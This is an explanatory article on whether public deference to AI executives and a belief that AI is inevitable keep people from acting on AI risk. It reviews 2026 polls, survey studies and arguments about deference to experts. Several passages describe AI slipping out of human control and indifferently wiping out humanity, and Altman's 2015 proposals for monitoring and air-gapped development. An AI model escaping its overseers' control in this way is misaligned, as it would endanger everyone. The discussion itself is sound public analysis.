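# Public deference to AI company executives, the claim that AI is inevitable, and willingness to act on AI risk

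## What is the claim that people defer to AI executives?

Campaigners and writers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often say that two beliefs keep most people from doing anything about it. The first is that the executives who run the leading AI companies know something that outsiders do not, and the second is that nobody can stop the technology. On this account, people who drop these beliefs become more willing to sign a petition, donate, protest or vote on the issue.

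### Frontier AI, its executives and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can answer questions, write software and interpret images, while older AI programs did a single job such as playing chess. Most people use these models as chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, but the companies have a larger aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue against that aim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe chatbots as "a pit stop along the way" to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human ability, in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* on the book's website. Forecasts by the executives fit this description. Pillay reported in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (2025) that Sam Altman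 of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expected in April 2025 that within four years their systems would do most work possible on a laptop at least as well as people.

AI executives are the chief executives and other senior leaders of companies that build frontier AI. Besides Altman and Musk, Pillay's article covered Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

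People use the phrase "AI risk" for almost anything that could go wrong with AI. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a typical list in an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026): lost jobs, extreme concentration of wealth, surveillance, fake sexual images, and AI systems that slip out of human control. The argument about deference mostly concerns AI risk in a narrower sense, the possibility of severe, large-scale harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and human extinction.

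In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), a post on his blog, Altman explained how loss of control could happen without a malevolent machine. He wrote that a superhuman system might not care about people and might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that humans currently use. He compared this to people washing their hands without any ill will towards bacteria.

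### The four links

The argument runs as a chain:

1. People think that AI executives know better than they do, and so defer to them. Deference means accepting another's judgment in place of one's own because the other seems better placed to judge.
2. People think that the development of AI is inevitable, in other words that somebody will build more powerful AI whatever the public or governments decide.
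3. These beliefs keep people from acting.
4. Challenging the beliefs makes people act.

Campaigners usually add that both beliefs are false. They say that executives have no secret knowledge that should reassure people, and that governments could halt development if they chose. The beliefs can stop people from acting even if they are true, though campaigners could not then honestly argue people out of them.

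Harris gave a small example of deference from his own life on The Great Simplification. He said that people inside AI companies called him in January 2023 to tell him that a dangerous leap in capability was coming and that the race between companies was out of control. He had not been following AI closely, and he asked the caller, "Why don't you all have this handled already?" The anecdote illustrates how an intelligent outsider can hold this belief, but it doesn't show how many people share it.

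People can believe AI is inevitable in different senses, and each sense requires different evidence. A person may think that no one can prevent superintelligence from being built, or only that every office and school will end up using AI. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, an academic paper on narratives of AI inevitability, is largely about adoption. Someone could refuse to use a chatbot at work and still think superintelligence is unstoppable, or the reverse.

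Trust in whoever is in charge could lead to inaction in at least two ways. In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, says it thinks most people assume that smart people are in charge and will make sure things turn out well. News that AI might kill everyone clashes with this assumption, and people relieve the discomfort by dismissing the news. People could instead accept that the danger is real and leave it to the experts, as airline passengers leave turbulence to the pilot.

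Reluctance to protest may also cause fatalism, rather than the other way around. People who don't want to protest may find it convenient to believe that protest is useless, so finding that fatalists seldom protest would not show that fatalism stops them. Arguing such people out of the belief would change what they say about AI but not whether they protest. PauseAI also lists many other obstacles, including fear of ridicule, the lack of an instinctive fear of software, numbness to very large numbers of deaths, and the influence of what friends and neighbours treat as normal. Even if a campaign completely ended both deference to AI executives and the belief that AI is inevitable, any of these could still keep people from acting.

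The two beliefs also differ in mood, which is a problem for the last link. The belief that capable people have AI in hand is comforting, while the belief that nothing can stop it is closer to despair, and taking away the comfort may feed the despair. *AI is not inevitable*, a post by the founder of the campaign group Evitable, describes something close to this. It argues that climate change and other failures have taught more and more people that no one is in charge of preventing crazy decisions, and that a natural response is to give up on managing AI and hope for the best. The founder therefore sees two equally large tasks: getting people to understand how dire the situation is, and showing them that they still have power. If that diagnosis is right, a message that only discredited the executives could leave its audience more passive than before.

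Willingness to act means what people say they would do, such as signing a petition, donating, protesting or voting on an issue. People can say they would act without following through, so a change in willingness supports the argument less strongly than a change in what people do.

Campaign groups such as PauseAI and Evitable make the argument. So do Harris, who told a TED audience in *The Narrow Path* (2025) that there is no "secret room of adults", and Walther (2026), in *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*. Critics of the industry who care more about corporate power than about extinction agree with much of it. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report*, warn against accepting the industry's trajectory as "inevitable", and O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to the story that only the builders of superintelligence can keep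 humanity safe from it. Those who reject the argument mostly deny that there is a danger to act on. They include Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, and Newport, who argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines. Their objection doesn't address whether people defer to executives, since people could do so even if the danger did not exist.

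### Executives who warn and go on building

The argument starts from the puzzling fact that several of the people building frontier AI have publicly warned for many years that it could end human life.

Altman was warning about AI before OpenAI was founded. In 2015, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. In a companion post, he called on every government to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He wanted a new US agency to monitor companies' progress, and he suggested that beyond a certain point developers should work only on computers cut off from outside networks and require a human to intervene before each round of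 self-improvement. He thanked Amodei "especially" for reading drafts. Around the same time, he published a list of famously wrong forecasts titled *Technology predictions*. The last entry was the view that superhuman machine intelligence is ridiculous, which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people, 2015".

Critics most often quote a remark Altman made that June at a conference held by Airbnb. AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", he said, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", as Business Insider reported in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*. He may have been joking, but in the same interview he said that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, put that sum at four orders of magnitude above the Future of Life Institute's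 grant programme. Altman later co-founded OpenAI. In 2023, when ChatGPT was already a household name, he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* quotes that remark alongside the older ones.

The best-known warning is a joint statement, one sentence long, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation. It says that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* include Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, then the heads of three leading AI companies. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, also signed, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman, who then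 ran Inflection AI, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Among the scientists who signed were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it verified signatories by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta had signed.

The sentence contains no estimate of how likely extinction is and no call for anyone to stop building AI. The Center for AI Safety kept it short to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show people who took them seriously how many others did too. Individual executives have given estimates. Pillay reported that in February 2025 Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20 percent. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent.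 Yudkowsky and Soares quote Amodei's figure in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on their book's website, and compare it with the standard of bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

The puzzle concerns executives who talk this way, and not all of them do. Pichai told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and Nadella said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AI reaching human-level generality.

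Their usual explanation is the race. Amodei described his decisions to Pillay's readers as balanced on a knife's edge, because humanity may lose control if he builds too fast and authoritarian countries may win if he builds too slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that rivalry and money explain part of the behaviour, but they put more weight on more common failings. Engineers get used to risks that would horrify outsiders, founders of new companies overrate their chances, and people can repeat an alarming belief without feeling it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these are guesses about other people's minds, but they had spoken to many of the founders before the companies existed.

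People who hear AI executives warn of danger and see them keep building may interpret this in different ways. Some may take the warnings at face value and conclude that the danger is real and the executives are taking the risk anyway. Others may give more weight to the conduct, reasoning that nobody would build something they expected to kill their own children, so the executives must have a plan and the danger must be under control. More cynical listeners may decide that the warnings are advertising. That view has some logic, since talk of danger also reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, as Axios noted in *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026).

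The deference argument holds that the public believes the danger is under control, which is an odd kind of deference. Anyone who adopted Amodei's judgment would put the chance of catastrophe between one in ten and one in four, and would presumably be alarmed. People who stay calm are disregarding what executives say and relying on the confidence that executives' behaviour seems to imply. Cynics who never saw any danger also take no action, but without deferring to anyone. Inaction alone is therefore weak evidence of which view a person holds.

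### Competence, motives and acquiescence

"Trust" can mean trust in someone's competence or trust in their motives, and a person can have one without the other. A patient may let a surgeon operate because she believes he knows what he is doing, even if she thinks he is vain and greedy. An heir relies on a trustee's loyalty, but a loyal trustee can still invest badly. For a company executive, trust in motives means believing that he or she will act in the public's interest. People can also acquiesce, which means going along with decisions without trusting those who make them, because resistance seems useless. A household with only one water supplier, for example, can keep paying its bill without either kind of trust.

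Deferring to AI executives requires trusting their competence, at least relative to one's own. It is less clear how much it requires trusting their motives. A person might believe that executives understand their systems far better than anyone else does but will put their companies first. That person would have reason to be alarmed that "they know something we don't." Evidence that the public considers AI executives selfish would therefore not show whether it also considers them better informed. Even if people think executives are brilliant, they may not leave the decision to them.

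Belief that AI is inevitable fits acquiescence better than deference, though the two look the same from the outside because nobody protests in either case. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* offers a forceful version of this reading, arguing that the public would probably end the whole enterprise if it were put to a vote. This is a critic's prediction, and no such vote has been held. If it is anywhere near right, however, a campaign to destroy the public's faith in AI executives would be attacking something that many people do not have, and those who did lose faith could still believe they had no alternative.

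## How far does the public trust AI executives?

Most Americans say they have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, 45 percent said they had no trust at all in these leaders, 29 percent said "not so much", 21 percent said "some" and 3 percent said "a lot".

The question behind these figures did not specify what people were trusting the leaders to do, so the figures are weaker evidence against public deference to AI executives than they seem. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question survey from November, has the same limitation. A low score may reflect doubts about the executives' motives, competence or both, and only doubts about competence are evidence against deference to their knowledge.

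### Trust in motives

When pollsters ask more specific questions about trust, they usually ask whose interests executives serve. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reported for the Pew Research Center on 4 December that few Americans are confident that the leaders of tech companies will act in the public's best interests. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an October opinion article for TIME, wrote that most American voters don't trust AI leaders to make decisions in society's best interests.

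The most detailed results are for young adults. In August the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a survey that asked 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine tech leaders to act responsibly on AI (Euronews, 2026). *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) lists most of the scores. Distrust was highest for Alex Karp of the software company Palantir (81 percent) and the investor Peter Thiel (79 percent), neither of whom runs a company that builds frontier AI. It was 71 percent for Zuckerberg, 70 percent for Musk and 69 percent for Altman. Nadella was the most trusted, at 35 percent. *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) reported that more than three in four respondents distrusted Amodei.

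"Responsibly" is ambiguous, since people can fail to act responsibly through recklessness or incompetence. Journalists took it to be about motives. TechSpot, for example, described Nadella's 35 percent as people who believed in his intentions. The scores also probably overstate how many people hold a settled view. At least 65 percent of respondents distrusted each leader on the list. For Nadella, that 65 percent and the 35 percent who trusted him add up to 100, leaving no share for people who had never heard of him. Some respondents presumably chose "don't trust" for names they didn't recognise, which may partly explain why Amodei scored worse than Altman.

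Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31 percent in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so it is only weak evidence about trust in the companies that build it.

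Distrust of the industry is older than the 2026 polls. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a compilation by an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, includes an August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 82 percent of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate themselves. It also includes an April 2025 Pew survey in which 59 percent of the public and 55 percent of AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Since the experts' figure is so close to the public's, ignorance of the field probably doesn't explain the public's distrust.

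Trust varies with politics and age. Republicans are the most trusting group in the Gallup survey, though their trust in businesses fell from 41 to 35 percent in a year. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of company reputations, compared with a gap of 1 point in 2024. In the Gallup survey, trust fell most among people aged 18 to 29. Their trust in businesses dropped from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent.

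### Trust in competence

Between May and July 2023, 1,099 US adults took the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, an academic survey. One question was whether they trusted that "the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions". The questions discussed so far don't cover control, or whether AI companies understand what they are building. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, scored a "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7.

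The average was about 3.4, slightly on the "no" side of "not sure". (The paper prints 4.84, but it gives the same average and spread for a question about governments, which suggests a copying error. The 3.4 follows from the paper's average of 3.34 for its three questions on AI companies combined.) The same people averaged 3.19 on whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits. So in 2023, Americans doubted the companies' control of AI almost as much as their motives.

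This is limited evidence against deference. Controlling all future versions of an AI is a very demanding standard, and a person could doubt that anyone will meet it while still believing that the companies know far more about the danger than outsiders do. The survey is also more than three years old, from a time when ChatGPT had been out for only a few months.

The AIMS data suggest that people don't fully separate AI companies' motives from their competence. The third question on the companies was how far people trusted them. Bullock and colleagues report a reliability score for the three questions that implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 between any two of them, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who think the companies are greedy therefore probably also tend to doubt their control. Low scores on motives are weak evidence of low trust in competence.

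People do credit AI companies with being good at making useful products. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked people whether they agreed with a list of favourable statements about US AI companies. Some were about the companies' products, such as that they keep getting better, and others were about the companies' sincerity about limiting harm or their leaders' credibility. The most positive associations were practical, led by access to information and scientific research. But a company can make useful products without knowing whether a much more powerful successor would be safe, and the argument about AI risk depends on knowledge of safety.

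People who distrust AI executives may still trust AI products. Young adults were hostile to AI executives in the Generation Lab survey, but they were the age group most likely to trust information from AI in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. In that poll, 26 percent of people born between 1997 and 2008 thought they could trust such information most or almost all of the time, compared with 6 percent of people born between 1928 and 1945.

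In the March poll, 76 percent of respondents also said that businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. This fits the belief that companies know something the public does not, since people who complain of secrecy presumably think there is something to disclose. But that thought is more likely to alarm them than to reassure them.

Most people are worried about AI, whatever they believe about the executives' knowledge. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. Few people would answer this way if they thought capable people had the danger under control. Respondents were more worried about people misusing AI (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent), but neither worry suggests much faith in the people in charge. The polls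 are therefore strong evidence against the comforting form of deference, but they provide much less evidence about whether people think executives are better informed.

### Agreement with executives' statements

If people defer to executives, they should give weight to what executives say, and a 2026 poll seems to bear on whether they do. YouGov, polling for The Economist from 29 May to 1 June, showed respondents statements adapted from remarks by well-known people. *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) gives the sample as 1,604 adult citizens. Sixty-five percent agreed with Pichai that AI will open up ways of doing things that we cannot yet imagine. Fifty-four percent agreed with Altman that AI will change jobs as new technologies always have. Twenty-two percent agreed with Yudkowsky that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence,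 and 50 percent disagreed.

YouGov did not tell respondents who had made the statements, so nobody could have agreed with one because it came from Pichai. The results show that these ideas are popular, but not that the public trusts the executives or dismisses their critic. It is also unclear whether people got the ideas from executives, the news or their own experience, and whether a famous name would have made the ideas more or less persuasive. The same poll included two statements by Pope Leo XIV, and people who liked and disliked him agreed with them at similar rates, as one would expect if they didn't know whose words they were reading. To measure the influence of executives, a pollster could show the name to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves.

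The statements also covered different subjects. Pichai's was about new possibilities, Altman's was about work, and Yudkowsky's was a flat prediction of extinction. Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence would have made a fairer comparison. The wording of Yudkowsky's statement also helps explain how 22 percent could agree with it in June while 73 percent told Quinnipiac in September that they were concerned about human survival. A person can worry that AI might threaten humanity without thinking it is certain to kill everyone.

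### The pace of AI and outside rules

Questions about speed and regulation don't measure trust directly, but people who trusted the executives' judgement would have less reason to want someone else to overrule it. Pollsters found steady majorities for slower development throughout 2026. Pew Research Center published *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) in February. In the autumn, Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* on a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Fortune published the AP's own story on that survey as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

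| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

YouGov had asked a similar question in early May and got a slightly higher figure, 71 percent. In the AP-NORC survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought development was too fast. The age pattern is less clear. Fortune reported more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, but YouGov found adults under 45 a little more content with the pace than older adults.

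Support for halting AI development seems to shrink when people can choose something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not end it. When Quinnipiac offered four options that month for what US companies should do, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had found 64 percent support in October 2025 for an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to Public Citizen's compilation.

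Outside rules are more popular still. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. In the same sample, 24 percent had at least some trust in AI leaders. Since only 14 percent did not support the standards, at least 10 percent of respondents must have had some trust in the leaders and still wanted independent standards.

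People can support outside rules and still believe that executives understand AI. Patients similarly want regulators to test medicines even though drug companies know their own products best. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to test AI for safety, according to Public Citizen. This suggests that people may be quite willing to defer to experts on AI, provided the experts don't work for the companies.

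However, people who distrust the companies have no obvious politician or party to turn to. In the AP-NORC survey, 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well. People who distrust both the companies and the politicians may simply go along with what happens. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota who expected AI to take his job, described this acquiescence when he told the AP, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

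### Trust in companies and support for restraint

The argument about deference also predicts that people who trust AI companies will be less keen to restrain them, and the AIMS data fit that prediction. Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI with three questions, including one on support for public campaigns to slow it down, and support for bans with three more, on AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines. They then estimated how strongly each kind of trust predicted these views, controlling for age, sex, income, education, politics and other characteristics.

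The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. People whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation higher were 0.27 standard deviations lower in support for slowing AI and 0.11 lower in support for bans. People who trusted government more were more supportive of both slowing AI and bans.

When the researchers also accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was, perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support, at 0.49 for slowing and 0.59 for bans. The link between trust in companies and support for slowing fell by about half, to 0.14, and the link with bans disappeared. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter most through its effect on how risky AI seems. On that reading, people who trust the companies worry less and so see no need for a ban, which is close to what campaigners claim.

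The same numbers would appear if the influence ran in the opposite direction. People who see nothing alarming about AI have little reason to distrust those who build it or to ban it. A general enthusiasm for technology could also produce the pattern, by making people trusting, relaxed and opposed to restrictions. In either case, persuading someone that AI executives are untrustworthy might not change their view of the danger or of what to do about it. A survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Bullock and colleagues say that they could not test for causes. Their survey also measured opinions about policy rather than anything people did.

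A larger and newer study found no sign that people who trust technology companies are less in favour of regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. People with high confidence in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher than people with low confidence, after allowing for perceived risk, demographics and other attitudes. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. When Lundgren and Tallberg instead counted everyone who scored 5 or more as a supporter, the odds of support were about 30 percent higher among people with high confidence, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

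The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Agreeing that AI requires regulation is a much weaker position than wanting to slow or ban it. Someone who trusts a company may welcome sensible rules for it but oppose a halt. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked about technology companies in general, which include firms that have little to do with frontier AI.

Their main experiment comes closer to measuring deference, because it tested who people wanted to make the rules. Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, and about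 3 points less likely if firms rather than governments would write the rules. Who wrote the rules mattered less to people with high trust in technology companies, but even they slightly preferred governments.

Countries differed more on who should write the rules than on whether there should be rules. Average support for regulation ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, with the United States at 5.4. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to write the rules, Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards the firms. Lundgren and Tallberg link the openness to private rules in Brazil and South Africa to earlier research finding that people favour alternatives to the state where it is less able to govern complex technologies. Brazilians may therefore prefer the firms because of doubts about their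 government rather than high regard for the firms.

The preference for government rules was also stronger among respondents who correctly answered three factual questions about AI. This fits the idea that people who know little about AI are more willing to leave it to those who seem to know more. But it is weak evidence of deference, because the comparison was exploratory and people who know about AI may differ from others in many ways.

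## Why would people assume that AI executives know something they do not?

The 2026 polls show that many people distrust AI executives' motives, but not whether people think executives know something reassuring about the danger. People might think so for at least five reasons. They may be relying on experts, as everyone does, or reasoning that nobody would build something that could kill them. They may also want to feel safe, take their cue from how calm others seem, or assume that rich and famous people are good at most things. Almost all the evidence about these tendencies comes from other subjects, such as energy policy and staged emergencies, so it can make an explanation plausible for AI but can't confirm it.

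### Reliance on experts

People take most of what they believe about science, medicine and machinery on somebody else's word. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that this is rational. He held that if a layperson has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a belief, she has good reason to share it, even if she could never do or follow the research herself. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If people could rationally believe only what they had the evidence for themselves, the physicists could not rationally believe their own paper.

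Hardwig concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A layperson can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good. By this standard, a layperson is sensible to assume that Hassabis knows more about AI than she does.

But Hardwig made exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, and AI executives have an enormous one. When experts disagree, as they do about whether AI could cause human extinction, she has nobody to defer to, and Hardwig thought she should then suspend judgment or admit that her choice has no rational basis.

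Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered the harder case of a novice choosing between two experts. He suggested that she compare their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and how many other experts agree with each.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can't check most claims in a field, but some become easy to check later. Only someone with the right training can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. AI executives have a checkable record of building systems that work. People will also be able to check some of their forecasts, including the one by Altman and Musk about work done on laptops. But nobody has a track record of controlling AI that far surpasses human ability, because nobody has had to do it yet.

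Interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cited a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A listener who considered AI executives' interests would discount their reassurances. She would give more weight to their warnings, which seem to go against those interests, unless she thought the warnings were advertising.

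Agreement among experts counts for less than it seems to if they influence each other. Suppose that X and Y both believe a claim H, for example that companies can keep more powerful AI under control. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely they are to believe H if it is true than if it is false:

P(X and Y believe H | H true) / P(X and Y believe H | H false) = [P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

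If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when H is true, the last ratio is 1 and Y's agreement is no further evidence for H. For example, suppose X would believe H with probability 0.8 if H were true and 0.4 if it were false. A novice who started at 50 percent should move to 67 percent on learning X's view. Learning that Y agrees should then move her to 80 percent if Y is equally reliable and reached that view independently, but leave her at 67 percent if Y just follows X.

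AI executives are not independent in this sense. They compete for the same staff and investors, and some, such as Altman and Amodei, have known each other since at least 2015. Academic researchers such as Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, are better placed to add evidence of their own.

Credentials are weaker evidence of what an executive knows than of what a doctor knows. Other doctors have checked the knowledge of someone with a medical degree, whereas a chief executive holds the post because a board or a group of investors trusted them to run a company.

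Reliance on experts therefore explains well why people would think AI executives know more than the public does, but it doesn't explain why people would find this comforting. A person who followed Hardwig's or Goldman's advice would end up worried or undecided.

### Inference from what the builders do

People may take more comfort from what executives do than from what they say. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can be used to check how reassuring the executives' decision to keep building AI should be.

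Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that more powerful AI is dangerous, meaning that it would kill everyone, including its builders. She assumes that builders would proceed with probability 0.9 if it were safe and 0.2 if it were dangerous. She then sees them proceed:

P(dangerous | they proceed) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18%

She has good reason to feel better. But suppose each company expects its rivals to build the AI anyway, so it would proceed with probability 0.85 even if the AI were dangerous. Then the chance of danger falls only to about 49 percent, and she has learned almost nothing. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that her inference depends on whether companies would stop if the AI were dangerous.

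It also depends on whether builders can tell that they are in danger. If they notice the danger only half the time, and otherwise act as though AI were safe, the probability that they proceed when AI is dangerous is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

| Assumption about builders | Chance they proceed if AI is safe | Chance they proceed if it is dangerous | Chance of danger after seeing them proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
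| They notice danger and usually stop | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% |
| They notice danger half the time | 0.9 | 0.55 | 38% |
| Competition keeps them going | 0.9 | 0.85 | 49% |
| They cannot tell at all | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

There is some evidence that people building AI don't stop when they think the danger is high. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025). Google's chief executive, whose company was racing to build more powerful AI, said that the underlying risk of AI wiping out humanity was "actually pretty high". He argued that as the risk rose, people would be more likely to rally and prevent a catastrophe. Someone who reasons this way can expect serious danger and still keep building.

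There is also reason to doubt that builders would notice the danger. PauseAI quotes Bengio on why he took so long to worry about the technology he helped invent. He found it hard to accept that decades of his own work might be dangerous, and said, "I didn't want to think too much about it". PauseAI also gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. The engineer Roger Boisjoly predicted in 1986 that it would blow up and fought to stop the launch, but his managers did not want to believe him. A spectator would have taken the decision to launch as a sign that the people who understood the shuttle thought it was safe.

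The inference may feel stronger than it is because several companies are building AI. With the first set of numbers, seeing three companies proceed independently would cut the chance of danger from 50 percent to about 1 percent. But if the second and third companies proceed only because the first did, they add no evidence, like Goldman's followers, and the chance stays at 18 percent.

The inference only works for harms that would fall on the builders themselves. An executive could expect AI to put millions of other people out of work and still build it. The inference also can't have reassured most Americans, given how many told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. Some people may still make it, or partly accept it and remain uneasy.

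### Trust as a comfort

People might also trust those in charge because the alternative is frightening. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, proposed that people who feel out of their depth on an important issue feel dependent on the government to deal with it. Criticizing something they depend on is uncomfortable, so they come to trust the government more, and then they avoid information that might undermine that trust. Shepherd and Kay tested parts of this chain in five studies.

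In one study, 48 Canadian students read about two obscure energy technologies, either in plain words or in technical jargon, then rated their trust in government agencies to manage them on a scale from 1 to 9. The students who read the jargon trusted the agencies more, with an average rating of 6.31 against 5.39, although one might expect people to have less faith in anyone's ability to manage something very complicated. Another 46 students read about a biofuel, with a similar result (5.37 against 4.53). Those who read the harder text were also more likely to think that pictures of dependence represented the relationship between the government and the public, and this statistically accounted for part of the difference in trust.

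Shepherd and Kay then tested the whole chain with 58 Canadian adults in spring 2010, during the economic downturn. People who read a complex account of how the economy works trusted the government more to manage it than people who read a simple one (4.94 against 3.66). They also felt more dependent on the government and were keener to avoid economic news. They ticked about 5 items on a list of 18 things they could do to get through the recession, compared with about 7 for people who read the simple account.

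Two larger studies of Americans looked at whether people avoid information. Shepherd and Kay told 163 people that the United States had either 40 or 240 years of oil left. Among those told 40 years, people who found energy management complicated were more likely to prefer not to know how bad things were, but there was no clear link among those told 240. In the other study, 197 people rated how much they wanted to read articles about the economy based on their headlines. Among those who felt most affected by the recession, a complex explanation of the economy reduced interest in articles that sounded negative or ambiguous, but not in ones that sounded positive. Among people who felt less affected, it increased interest in the negative-sounding articles.

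These results fit AI in some respects. The subject is complicated, and campaigners say it is urgent. Someone who hears, in terms they can't follow, that AI could kill everyone within a few years may well prefer to think that somebody has it under control. The studies also mostly measured trust in competence, which is the kind of trust that deference requires. One item in the biofuel study, for example, was whether the agencies "know what they are doing".

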